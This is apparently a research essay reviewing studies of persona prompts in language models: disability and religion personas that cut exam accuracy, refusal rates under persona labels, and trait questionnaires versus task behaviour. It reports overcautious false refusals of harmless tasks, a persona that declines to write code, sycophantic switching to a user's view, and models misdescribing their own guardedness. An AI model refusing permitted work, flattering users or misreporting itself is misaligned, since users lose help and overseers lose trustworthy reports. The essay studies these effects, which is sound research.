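One of the three instructions named the persona and added, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." Another told the model to adopt the identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The third told it to take the role and said it was critical to stay true to the role's "characteristics and attributes".

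These sentences make it hard to count the abstentions as trait generalisation, because the developer who writes them has asked the model to limit what it can do. The case is therefore *mirrored* on the five-step scale. The model supplied the *associated* part, the stereotype that a disabled person can't do mathematics, but we can't tell whether it would have acted on that stereotype without the instruction.

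Gupta and colleagues can reply that accuracy held up when they used the same instructions for "Human", "a man" and "a woman", so the instructions alone didn't cause the losses. A model that followed them accurately would also have lost nothing as a physically disabled person, because physical disability doesn't stop anyone from knowing history. The abstentions therefore depended on the stereotype, which is enough to support the researchers' main claim that the model is biased. But this doesn't show whether a stated identity causes behaviour the prompt never mentions, because the abstentions may have depended on the instructions just as much.

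Testing this requires giving the label alone. The researchers tried "You are {persona}.", with the persona's name filled in, as one of ten candidate instructions, but didn't use it in the study. To select instructions, they had the model play an "18-year-old physically-disabled Jewish blonde African-American queer" and checked whether it correctly gave its age, religion, hair colour and so on. They dropped any wording that failed, then chose three varied ones from the rest. That was sensible for a study of role-playing models, but all three wordings push the model towards the role.

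Averaged over the three instructions, accuracy fell by 40% for the physically disabled persona. Under one instruction it fell by 53%, so the average drop under the other two was roughly 34%. Changing the wording while keeping the same label therefore changed the drop by almost 20 percentage points, which is some indirect evidence that the instruction itself contributed to the effect. Gupta and colleagues don't name the instruction with the largest drop, but the objection would be stronger if it was the one about knowledge and abilities.

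Their tests of remedies used the "take the role" instruction, which doesn't mention knowledge or ability. Before any remedy, the physically disabled persona still scored below the able-bodied one by 71% in world history, 42% in law, 38% in mathematics and 26% in physics. So the model didn't need an explicit request to limit its abilities, although the instruction was to stay true to the persona's attributes, and the only attribute in the prompt was a disability.

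### A physically disabled historian

The researchers tried to remove the bias by adding text to the prompt. They tested twelve additions on two pairs of personas, with four subjects for each pair. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy from one persona to the other, averaged over the four subjects. Different wordings of the same idea have separate figures.

| Text added | Able-bodied to physically disabled | Atheist to religious |
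|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 53% |
| Do not refuse | 48%, 26% | 51%, 46% |
| Avoid stereotypes | 35%, 33% | 40%, 44% |
| This role is as able as any human | 25%, 25% | 54%, 59% |
| Do your best within the limits of the role | 39%, 51% | 83%, 71% |
| This person has expertise (no field named) | 48%, 26%, 50% | 64%, 74%, 20% |
| An occupation that suits the subject | 6% | 1% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the general instructions had little or no effect. This slightly overstates the result for the disabled persona, whose gap shrank by almost half under some wordings. But the request "Don't refuse to answer the question" didn't help with either pair, and no general instruction came close to removing both gaps. Telling a model not to refuse might fail because the model can still play someone who knows no physics and give a wrong answer.

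Asking the model to do its best did not reduce the gap. The two wordings of this request told it to make an effort "while staying within the scope of this role" or within its "confines". For the religious persona, the average gap rose from 53% to 83% with the first wording and to 71% with the second. The disabled persona showed no clear change. Because the religious label stayed the same and the researchers only reminded the model again to respect the role's limits, this is the study's best evidence that the order to stay in character contributed to the losses, at least for that persona.

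Adding an occupation worked much better. When the researchers replaced "a physically disabled person" with "a physically disabled historian" and compared it with an able-bodied historian, the gap in world history fell from 71% to 2.5%. In law it fell from 42% to 0.5%, and a religious chemist did almost as well in chemistry as an atheist one. The remedy has limited practical use because developers rarely know in advance which subject a user will raise, but it offers a clue to how the model interprets an identity.

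One reading is that the model treats the prompt's description of a person as complete. A real physically disabled person also has an education, a job and hobbies, but the prompt mentioned none of these, so ChatGPT-3.5 inferred the person's abilities from the disability alone. Once the prompt added "historian", playing the role meant knowing history. Linnea's disclaimers would fit this reading too, since librarianship was the only profession in her prompt.

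A simpler explanation is that the model treats "historian" as an instruction to get history right, much as Opus treated "minimalist" as an instruction to write short code. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with combined personas count somewhat against this. ChatGPT-3.5 scored higher as a physically disabled religious person than as a physically disabled person or as a religious person. Neither label suggests any skill in the exam subjects, and each on its own had lowered accuracy by more than a third. Apparently the second attribute weakened the effect of the first. The researchers suggest that each label lowers accuracy on different questions, and that where one does, the other helps. On either reading, it is harder to explain why adding "an expert in the subject" failed. That phrase should also have worked as an instruction to get the answers right, but it left the gap for the disabled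 persona at 50%.

### Does the effect persist?

Within the study, the effect of a persona differed between models, and newer models did not always show a smaller one. GPT-4-Turbo scored significantly differently from "Human" under five of twelve personas, and the gap between its disabled and able-bodied personas was far smaller than ChatGPT-3.5's. But the later release of ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the earlier one, with significant drops under all twelve. Llama 2 had significant drops under ten and showed more bias by gender than by disability.

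All four models are now obsolete. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a 2026 frontier model with the disability and religion personas and room for a written answer. Related tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show small effects when the prompt gives only a label, but they weren't designed to detect abstentions.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, gave MMLU questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B under bare labels such as "You are a migrant." They compared ten pairs of personas within three groups (sex, ethnicity and type of migrant). Across four models and 18 subjects, that made 720 comparisons of 100 questions each. Five differences were significant, and two remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone could produce up to 36 significant differences at the usual 5% threshold.

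This test would have detected a loss as large as the disabled persona's. A drop from 60 correct answers out of 100 to 39 is statistically significant however the errors are distributed, so we can rule out effects of that size for the labels the researchers used. But they didn't include disability or religion, which had produced the largest losses in ChatGPT-3.5. They also told the models to reply with a single letter, which ruled out a reply such as "As a migrant, I don't know physics." The result is therefore almost no evidence about abstention, though it is good evidence against large hidden errors.

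The same four models were still sensitive to demographic labels. When the label described the user and the user asked what salary to request, the salaries they suggested differed significantly between groups in 111 of 400 comparisons. This effect is related to persona effects but is not one, because the label described the user rather than an identity for the model to adopt.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) ran the closest test of the objection about wording. They put 41 personas into four prompt formats: the bare phrase ("a disabled person"), the same phrase after "You are", and two instructions from Gupta and colleagues. They also varied the wording of the questions and the randomness of the output, for 48 settings in all. The average difference in a persona's accuracy between any two settings ranged from about 1 percentage point for Qwen2.5 7B to 6.6 for the smaller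 Qwen2.5 1.5B.

The bare phrase gave the most stable results for nearly all models and measures, and the two borrowed instructions gave the least stable. Telling a model to mirror a persona seems to make its performance depend more on incidental details of the test. The researchers found that the best and worst personas changed with the settings, and they warn against inferring a specific bias from a ranking under one setting. Their measures show how much results vary, not whether a disabled persona's performance drops more when the prompt mentions its abilities, so they don't settle the objection. They did find a noticeable accuracy gap within the disability category in Llama 3.2 1B, and smaller ones in the larger Llama and the Qwen models. None of their models exceeds 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the large systems that companies deploy.

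Instability of a few points can't explain ChatGPT-3.5's drops of more than 35%, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps in the original study. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured effects from irrelevant names and colours, which is another reason for caution.

Two other experiments suggest that a label on its own does little. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swapped 16 identities into otherwise identical prompts and measured the probability of the correct answer. For a student described in negative terms, the average difference was about a quarter of a percentage point, which was statistically significant but far too small for a user to notice. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) tested decisions rather than knowledge. In an emergency scenario, GPT-4o showed no differences by gender or race with no persona or a general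 one. Differences appeared after the model wrote a persona statement for that scenario. As with the exam questions, the identity mattered more when other text connected it to the task.

Labels can still affect how newer models write. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) asked models including Qwen3 and Mistral Medium to classify possible hate speech and explain their reasoning. Every model wrote text that was much easier to read when its persona had no formal education than when its persona had higher education. The models sometimes reasoned in the first person as the character and sometimes discussed the character from outside. A model that only discusses the character has less reason to abstain because of the character's limits, so a count of abstentions on current models would need to separate these two kinds of response.

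## Refusals set off by the persona label

When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't do calculations, it was declining in character. A model can also decline because it rejects the persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote a reply that begins, "I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence". That reply isn't evidence of what behavior the model associates with gay people, because the model never took the role.

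Both replies count as refusals, but only the first could be trait generalisation. The second probably comes from safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful or improper requests. The persona alone can trigger such a refusal, but sometimes only the persona and the task together do. For example, a model may solve logic puzzles under a Muslim persona but decline to rate insults under the same persona.

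### A rule for sorting refusals

To tell refusing in character from refusing the character, start with the reason the model gives:

- If the reason is a fact about the character, such as a job, a belief or a supposed inability, the model is refusing in character.
- If the model denies being the character, answers as an AI or calls the role improper, it is refusing the character, even if it also names the persona.
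- If there is no reason, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with this request", the reply stays unsorted until someone has run more tests.

One test pairs the same persona with several ordinary requests, and the other repeats the original request without the persona. If the model declines everything under the persona, it is probably objecting to the persona. If it declines only what such a person might be expected to decline, it is more likely to be in character. If it also declines the original request without the persona, the persona isn't needed to explain the refusal. The tests are worth running even when the model gives a reason, because its own explanation may be wrong.

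### Thirty versions of a helpful assistant

Luz de Araujo and Roth's study of 162 personas is a better test of bare labels than the one by Gupta and colleagues, because its persona prompt was only "You are a" followed by the persona, with no instruction to stay in character. Seven models answered exam questions, questions about popular misconceptions and questions designed to reveal social bias. They also filled in attitude questionnaires and rated tweets for offensiveness and racism.

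To control for the effect of wording on refusals, the researchers used the same 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as they had for test scores. The models always produced the most probable continuation, so random sampling could not add to the differences between paraphrases.

They calculated the standard deviation of the refusal rates across the 30 control wordings and within each of twelve persona categories, such as race or religion. A category exceeded the control if its standard deviation was larger.

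The number of categories above the control ranged from four in GPT-4 to all twelve in Mistral 7B. Ideologies, political figures and specific professions exceeded the control in every model, and race and sexuality did in six of the seven.

For ideologies and political figures, the models were probably refusing to play the character. The "person with fascism ideology" had an average refusal rate of 10.53%, compared with 3.85% for the next ideology, nationalism. Adolf Hitler had the highest rate among the political figures, at 12.09%. A developer might well train a model not to speak as a fascist, but there is no apparent reason a fascist would decline to answer an exam question.

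The professions are closer to the librarian case, since few people would object to a model playing a dentist. But different models refused different professions, so there was no common pattern to explain. The researchers found refusals by matching text patterns and did not count the reasons separately, so we can't tell whether any of these models declined because a person in that job would have.

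Another weakness of the control is that it measures sensitivity to wording for only one bland role, and a model might be much more sensitive to the wording of a label for race or sexuality. The study's results for near-synonyms suggest that this happens. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time with the label "black person" but only 3.00% with "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse with the label "black person" as with "african-american person", and three times as likely with "homosexual person" as with "gay person".

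These pairs are not exact synonyms, as Luz de Araujo and Roth note for the first one, but the two labels in each pair describe nearly the same character. If Gemma had been refusing in character, the two rates should have been similar. The gap of almost 26 percentage points suggests that it was reacting to the wording. So even when a category varies more than the control, much of that variation can come from wording.

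GPT-4's refusals to play politicians also show why the reason a model gives for refusing needs checking. On the questionnaires, it declined 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician, explaining that it could not respond as a real person. But it declined only 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg, a socialist revolutionary who was also a real person.

### Fifteen groups and sixteen models

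The persona may matter little compared with the choice of model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared how persona, model, task and prompt wording affect refusals. The study used 15 labels for gender, race, religion and disability, and 16 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. All three tasks are harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal.

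The nine prompt templates combined three phrasings with three levels of freedom in the reply. With 15 labels, that made 135 possible prompts for each text. The researchers drew ten of these at random for each text, which kept labels and templates roughly balanced and gave each model 127,010 prompts.

When given personas, the models refused an average of 14.68% of the time on the offensiveness task, 5.64% on the politeness task and 1.37% on the sentence task. The offensiveness average describes hardly any of the models, because two old ones, Llama 2 7B and 13B, account for about 70% of it. The median model refused only about 2% of the time.

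Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues plot the refusal rates without personas and state the difference for five models. From those differences, we can calculate the following rates for the offensiveness task.

| Model | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% |

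If the other eleven models refused equally often with and without personas, the average without them would be about 10.9%, so most of the 14.68% would have nothing to do with personas. Llama 2 13B, for instance, refused to judge offensive text three-quarters of the time even without a persona. But for Qwen1.5 32B and the two Gemma models, almost every refusal depended on the persona prompt.

Refusal rates for the label "Black" varied by model, from zero to 40%. Its average rate, 14.67%, was the highest, followed by "White" at 12.34%, while "man" averaged only 4.32%. The models were more likely reacting to a request that combined race with offensive language than refusing in character, because neither Black nor white people are known for declining to say whether a text is offensive. A statistical comparison ranked the model as the most important factor, followed by the task, the persona and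 the wording.

Treating these results as persona effects has two problems. First, the prompts didn't give the model an identity to adopt. For example, the question "would a Black person classify it as offensive or not offensive?" calls for a prediction about a group, and a model could reasonably reply that Black people don't all agree. Removing the persona label also changed the question, because the model then only had to classify the text itself.

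The refusal count is also a problem. The researchers list five reasons a model might refuse, including inability to adopt the persona and lack of context, but they did not sort the replies by reason. A script counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a listed phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The list also includes "No" followed by a comma or full stop, so the script would count "No, a Black person would not find this offensive" as a refusal, even though it answers the question.

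We don't know how often this happened, but the study's regression gives some reason for concern. When models could answer freely, the odds of a counted refusal were about 80% lower for the template "A Black person would label this text as…" than for "would a Black person classify it as…". Only the second is a yes-or-no question. Such questions may also lead to more real refusals, so someone would have to read the replies to learn how many of the counted refusals were real.

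In some models, the refusal rate depended heavily on the permitted form of the answer, even though wording came last in the overall ranking. On offensiveness, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 40% when they could answer freely. Their overall averages imply that they almost never refused when told to reply with only a label. Llama 2 13B refused more often when limited to a label, roughly 94% of the time compared with 74% when it could answer freely. An experiment that allows only a label may therefore suppress refusals in one model and produce them in another.

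In their September 2025 preprint, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overestimated persona effects. They left this claim out of the abstract of the November workshop version, but kept the finding that personas affect refusals less as models become more capable. The Llama and Qwen results support this finding, but the Gemma results don't, because the first generation hardly refused and the second refused more. All of these models are now old, and none is large.

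### A tax evader answers a survey

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a psychological survey about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. They tested four identities, each stated in a one-sentence system prompt: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and "a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes".

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not answer as the tax evader. Asked whether it tended to see the world as pretty safe, it replied, "I'm not a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes", and added that tax evasion is illegal. The researchers presented each of the survey's 18 statements ten times. Seven of the 180 attempts failed, and Sonnet rejected the identity in the other 173. It answered all 18 statements under the other three identities.

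Under the rule above, this counts as refusing the character, because Sonnet denied being the persona whatever the statement was about. The survey itself can't have caused the refusal, since the same model completed it as an ordinary tax accountant. A script that searched for "I'm" near "tax accountant" would still have counted the reply as speaking in character.

The 173 rejections show that Sonnet responds consistently to this sentence, but they cover only one sentence and one model. None of the other seven models, including Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, declined any of the identities. So even when a persona is openly criminal, whether a model refuses the role depends on its safety training.

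A model can also accept the role and still become more cautious. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested the identities on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the four models they compared, the tax evader sentence increased refusals sharply and the plain tax accountant sentence did so modestly. The philosopher and AI agent sentences made little difference.

The tax evader persona also led models to answer more safely when the requests really were dangerous. We would expect the opposite from a model acting as someone who helps clients break the law. It seems more likely that the mention of a crime made the models respond more cautiously to whatever came next. The smaller effect of the ordinary accountant is harder to interpret. A model might decline because an accountant wouldn't know the answer, because it infers that a tax service should stick to tax, or because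 it associates tax with wrongdoing. The judge model recorded only whether each model had complied or refused, so its labels can't separate these explanations.

### What a refusal count can show

A raw count of refusals is enough to show that a model declines more often with one persona label than with another. This difference matters for fairness whatever its cause, because the user still goes without an answer. With a baseline and a paraphrase control, the count can also show whether the difference is larger than ordinary rewording produces.

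But the refusal count can't show that the model acted out the identity. A model that declines one request in ten because its character lacks the expertise gets the same score as a model that refuses to play the character one time in ten. A low count doesn't rule out trait generalisation either, because a model in character may hedge or give a worse answer without declining. To identify refusals made in character, researchers have to let the model explain its refusals, read the explanations and compare its behaviour across tasks.

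Salomon and colleagues quote one of the librarian's twelve replies without code. By this rule, it counts as an in-character refusal, because the model speaks as Linnea and offers to find books instead. The other eleven are probably in-character refusals too.

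## Personality profiles that state the trait and then measure it

A trait profile describes, at least in outline, how a person behaves, whereas a label such as "dentist" or "tax accountant" leaves the model to infer it.

Most profiles use the Big Five, the five broad traits by which psychologists most often describe personality. People get a score on each trait by rating how well short statements describe them.

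### A cooperative character who likes to cooperate

In the usual experiment, researchers put Big Five adjectives or scores in the prompt. They then give the model a personality questionnaire, or have people or another model rate the style of its text. If the results move towards the stated trait, the researchers conclude that the prompt worked.

One prompt in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) was "You are a character who is agreeable, cooperative, empathetic." The model then rated statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One of the agreeableness statements is "Likes to cooperate with others".

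To answer 5, the model only needs to know that "cooperative" and "likes to cooperate" mean the same thing. A stranger who had read the prompt could fill in the form without any idea how the character would treat a rude customer. So the 5 shows that the model can recognise a paraphrase, but not that it would cooperate more than usual. The adjective works like the cue sentence about Ron's short code.

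Ratings of style have a similar problem. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) used the neuroticism prompt "You are anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying." OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote the kind of distressed text the prompt described, and received the highest possible neuroticism score in every English-language casual chat.

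### How the two kinds of experiment differ

| | Trait profile | Role identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt states | A disposition, such as "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic" | Who someone is, such as a research librarian |
| What researchers measure | Questionnaire answers or style, and sometimes choices in a task | What the model does with a request, such as answering, hedging or declining |
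| Whether the measure repeats the prompt | Usually, for questionnaires and style; less so for tasks | No, unless the persona text contains a cue sentence |
| What failure looks like | The scores don't move, or they move but the choices don't | The model acts as it does without the persona, or changes in ways that don't fit it |

A profile study can get a positive result just because the model is repeating the traits stated in the prompt. A negative result is easy to recognise, though, because the prompt specifies which way the scores should move. A role identity doesn't specify this, so researchers have to rely more on their own judgement of whether the behaviour fits the role.

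### From twenty answers to nine other questionnaires

A questionnaire can test whether a model does more than paraphrase its prompt if the statements are far enough from the prompt's wording. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 people in China who had answered 20 Big Five items and nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and intolerance of uncertainty. They gave each person's 20 Big Five answers to models including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each model fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person.

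The main test was whether traits that go together in people also go together in the models' answers. Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of traits, first in the human answers and then in the model's. The human correlations closely predicted the model's, with *R*² above 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The models did much better than a baseline that used only the similarity in meaning between questionnaire items.

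In the steps they write out before answering, reasoning models first turned the 20 numbers into a short character sketch, such as a sensitive, imaginative person who is prone to worry. They then answered from the sketch. When the researchers supplied only the sketch, the pattern of correlations largely remained. These models can therefore extend a profile to matters that it doesn't mention.

The models also exaggerate the correlations found in people. For Gemini, the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones was 1.42, so a correlation of 0.50 among people would become about 0.71 in the model's answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to models answering more consistently than people, who misread items or lose concentration and so add noise that weakens the human correlations.

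We can roughly check how much of the slope this explains. Cronbach's alpha (α) measures how consistently people answer the items within a scale. It averaged 0.75 for the human answers and 0.87 for the models'. In the standard theory of tests, noise weakens the correlation between two scales like this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(α₁ × α₂)

With those averages, noise multiplies the human correlations by 0.75 and the models' by 0.87. If the true correlations were the same, the slope would be 0.87 / 0.75, or about 1.16. Even a model with no noise would only reach 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. Averages over many scales aren't conclusive, but some of the observed slope of 1.42 looks like stereotyping, in which the models give an anxious person every problem that people associate with anxiety.

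All nine questionnaires are self-reports, so the experiment shows what models can infer about a person's answers but does not establish whether the models would act on those inferences when given a task.

### Agreeable answers and unchanged choices

Han and colleagues tested the models' actions as well as their answers. They used 12 models trained to follow instructions, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One set of personas was agreeable, and the other was high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work towards goals, described with adjectives such as "disciplined" and "focused".

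They phrased each persona in three ways. The first was the "You are a character" sentence. The second was an instruction to respond in a way that matched the description. The third was an instruction to adopt the identity and answer in "strict accordance" with it, much like one of the instructions in Gupta and colleagues' disability experiments. Two of the three phrasings were therefore instructions to keep to the trait. They also ran the models with neutral prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", for comparison.

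The test for the agreeable personas measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer. It then got the same dilemma from a user who favoured the opposite answer and asked what the model thought. The sycophancy score is how often the model switched to the user's side. In human studies, agreeable people are more inclined to ingratiate themselves, so the persona should have raised the score.

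With the self-regulating personas, the model played a card game in which it chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Each good card added points, while a bad card subtracted points and ended the game. The prompt gave the number and value of each kind. Turning over more cards is riskier, and self-controlled people tend to take fewer risks, so the personas should have led the model to turn over fewer cards.

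Han and colleagues used logistic regressions to predict from the model's scores whether the prompt had included the persona. For each coefficient below, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by *e* raised to the power of that coefficient. A multiplier of 1 means that the score doesn't help predict whether the persona was present.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
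|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulating | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulating | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

The ranges cover the three phrasings. One could almost always identify the persona from the questionnaire answers, but the choices were only weakly related to it. The link with sycophancy was statistically significant for at least one phrasing, so the agreeable persona may have had a small effect. The coefficients measure how easily one could detect the persona, not how many more answers the model switched or how many fewer cards it turned.

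Han and colleagues conclude that personas steer how models describe themselves without reliably steering what they do. This summarizes the results fairly, but whether the choices were out of character depends on weak links between traits and behavior borrowed from human psychology. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds about 0.20. But these prompts stated the trait outright, so one might expect a larger effect than ordinary differences between people produce.

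The card game has a further problem, because its prompt included an instruction to maximise points. Suppose there are 30 good cards that gain 30 points each and two bad cards that lose 250 points each. After *k* good cards, turning over another raises the expected score as long as 30 × (30 − *k*) is greater than 2 × 250. That holds up to *k* = 13, so the best choice is 14 cards. A disciplined, goal-oriented character would choose 14, but so would anyone else who could do the sum. The model could therefore be in character even if the persona didn't change the number of cards it chose.

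The sycophancy test matches its persona better, since "agreeable" nearly means "inclined to agree". But a compassionate character might keep the answer it considers more compassionate. The score also counts only switches, so if the persona changed the model's moral judgement both times it answered, the score would not show it.

The models also couldn't write out any reasoning before they answered, because they could reply only with a number in the card game and with "yes" or "no" to the dilemmas. Han and colleagues list the absence of reasoning models as a limitation. A reasoning model might connect the persona to the task before choosing, as GPT-4o seemed to do by writing a persona statement in the emergency scenario. The results therefore apply to answers given without written reasoning by models that are now at least a year old.

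### When self-reports predict behaviour

Han and colleagues also compared self-reports with behaviour when the models had no persona. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and just 52% of those ran in the direction found in people. This might mean that questionnaires designed for people cover the wrong things for models.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models describe their own behavior accurately, using 300 new items about habits typical of language models, such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of their actual replies. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness, which covers caution and refusing, it was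 −0.14, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with 25 models even that could be chance. These models had no personas, but the result is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of how readily it hedges or refuses.

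Several members of Han's group then looked for conditions under which self-reports would predict behaviour. In Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 11 models answered questions about a specific intention, such as how carefully they meant to turn cards in this game. The researchers tested whether these answers or Big Five scores better predicted behaviour in four tasks. For each model, they varied the randomness settings and the neutral system prompt, then checked whether self-report and behaviour rose and fell together.

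When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at 0.47 and with card choices at 0.22. In a test of honesty, which compared the model's confidence with its accuracy, attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.67. The correlation averaged 0.40 across these three tasks, similar to the figure for people. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. In the fourth task, on implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

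The model's questionnaire answers were still in the conversation when it began the task, so they could have cued the behaviour that looks like transfer from self-description. For example, a model that had just agreed that it intends to turn cards carefully could have taken that answer as a cue to do so. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The correlation fell only to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy in much the same way in both versions, but the settings that made them more sycophantic in one version did not do so in the other. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate.

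The researchers then tried 30 character descriptions that varied in demographics, occupation and personality. These are closer to role identities than lists of adjectives are. Assigning a character made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of model-task pairs. But it didn't create a link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lacked one, and for honesty the correlation fell further, to 0.38.

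Kocielnik and colleagues take this as a warning that customised personas may sound distinct without acting distinctly. The correlation can't establish that, because it only measures whether characters who describe themselves differently also act differently. Suppose a librarian and a baker give the same answers about their intentions, but only the librarian declines to write code. The persona has changed the model's behaviour, but the self-reports wouldn't predict the change. The lack of a link between self-report and behaviour is therefore little evidence about whether an identity causes behaviour the prompt never mentions.

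### What a role adds to a stated trait

Real prompts often combine a trait with a job. Nagao and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 one of five traits or none, and one of three roles: a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there. The prompt also asked for an emotional style, a rational one, or neither. They generated 20 ten-turn conversations for each combination in English and another 20 in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed.

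Even with no trait in the prompt, the roles produced different impressions. In English, the model seemed more open as a chat partner and more conscientious as a salesperson or customer, although the role descriptions didn't mention curiosity or diligence. This is a mild case of a role adding something unstated. However, the salesperson and customer differed from the chat partner in the same way, and they have little in common besides the sale of a microwave. The purpose of the conversation may therefore explain the change better than the identity does, as Nagao and colleagues acknowledge. Having the salesperson chat with a friend after work could help separate the two explanations.

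The role also altered how much a stated trait mattered. When the researchers compared openness scores with and without the openness adjectives, the role accounted for about 42% of the variation and the stated trait for 25%. For neuroticism, the stated trait accounted for 93% and the role for 3%. As a salesperson, the model came across much the same under every personality prompt except the neurotic one, apparently because selling a microwave leaves little opportunity to be "artistic, curious, imaginative" but still allows a salesperson to express worry.

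These figures are based on ratings by another language model, Gemini. A second judge model also rated the English conversations, and its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No people rated the conversations, and the researchers did not measure whether the salesperson gave better or worse advice.

### One persona in nine wordings

Most of these experiments use only a few phrasings of each persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the phrasing can matter. The study used demographic labels instead of Big Five profiles, and Salomon and colleagues contrast it with the librarian study. Its 15 personas combined gender with race or ethnicity. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for these personas and answered opinion surveys as eight of them.

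Lutz and colleagues took their wordings from 47 earlier papers. They addressed the model directly ("You are a…"), described someone in the third person ("Think of a…"), or presented the persona's details as an interview. They indicated the group through an ordinary description such as "a Hispanic woman", through labelled categories, or through a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". This gave nine combinations, each with two phrasings.

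Self-descriptions have the same weakness as personality questionnaires, because a model can fill them with words from the prompt. The researchers therefore removed repeated demographic terms before analysing the text. The models also sometimes answered in another language, mostly when the persona was Hispanic, which couldn't be repetition because every prompt was in English.

For one model, OLMo 2 32B, the language of the self-descriptions depended almost entirely on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described a Hispanic persona in ordinary words and in the third person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were not in English. The figure was 72.2% when the same description followed "You are", and zero both in the interview format and when a surname replaced the description.

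This is trait generalisation from a bare label, because the prompt didn't mention another language, the behaviour fits a stereotype of Hispanic people, and it was rare for other groups. The interview wording wasn't neutral, though. It included the persona's earlier answers in English, which may have cued the model to keep using English. A surname is also a weaker signal than an explicit description. Even so, a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported that the label almost always causes the behaviour or that it never does, and the librarian study tried only one biography of Linnea.

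The opinion surveys were less sensitive to wording. For OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models, the average distance from real people's answers ranged only from 0.12 to 0.14 across the nine wordings. Zero is a perfect match, and random answers score about 0.25.

### Why an unstated trait might do more than a stated one

Adjectives such as "agreeable" and "supportive" hardly changed how often models gave in to users. But when Opus was given Linnea's biography, it sometimes declined to write code, which the biography didn't mention. It seems odd that a trait would have less effect when the prompt states it, but there are several possible reasons.

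One difference is that a role is more specific than a trait. "Agreeable" applies to every situation, so it gives the model little guidance about any one of them. An agreeable person could reasonably take either side of a moral dilemma. "Research librarian" suggests what someone knows and what people come to her for. It may also suggest which requests the chatbot is meant to handle.

Another possibility is that the stated trait had little left to change. Developers train chatbots to be supportive and cooperative, so an agreeable persona may describe how the model behaves anyway, as the personas in *ANIMASK* often did. A model that normally writes code on request would have to change its behavior much more to play someone who doesn't program.

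Training may also make some behaviours harder to change with a prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training could make what models say about themselves differ from what they do. If developers have trained a model not to flatter users, a few adjectives may not overcome that training. They may more easily get the model to decline a task politely.

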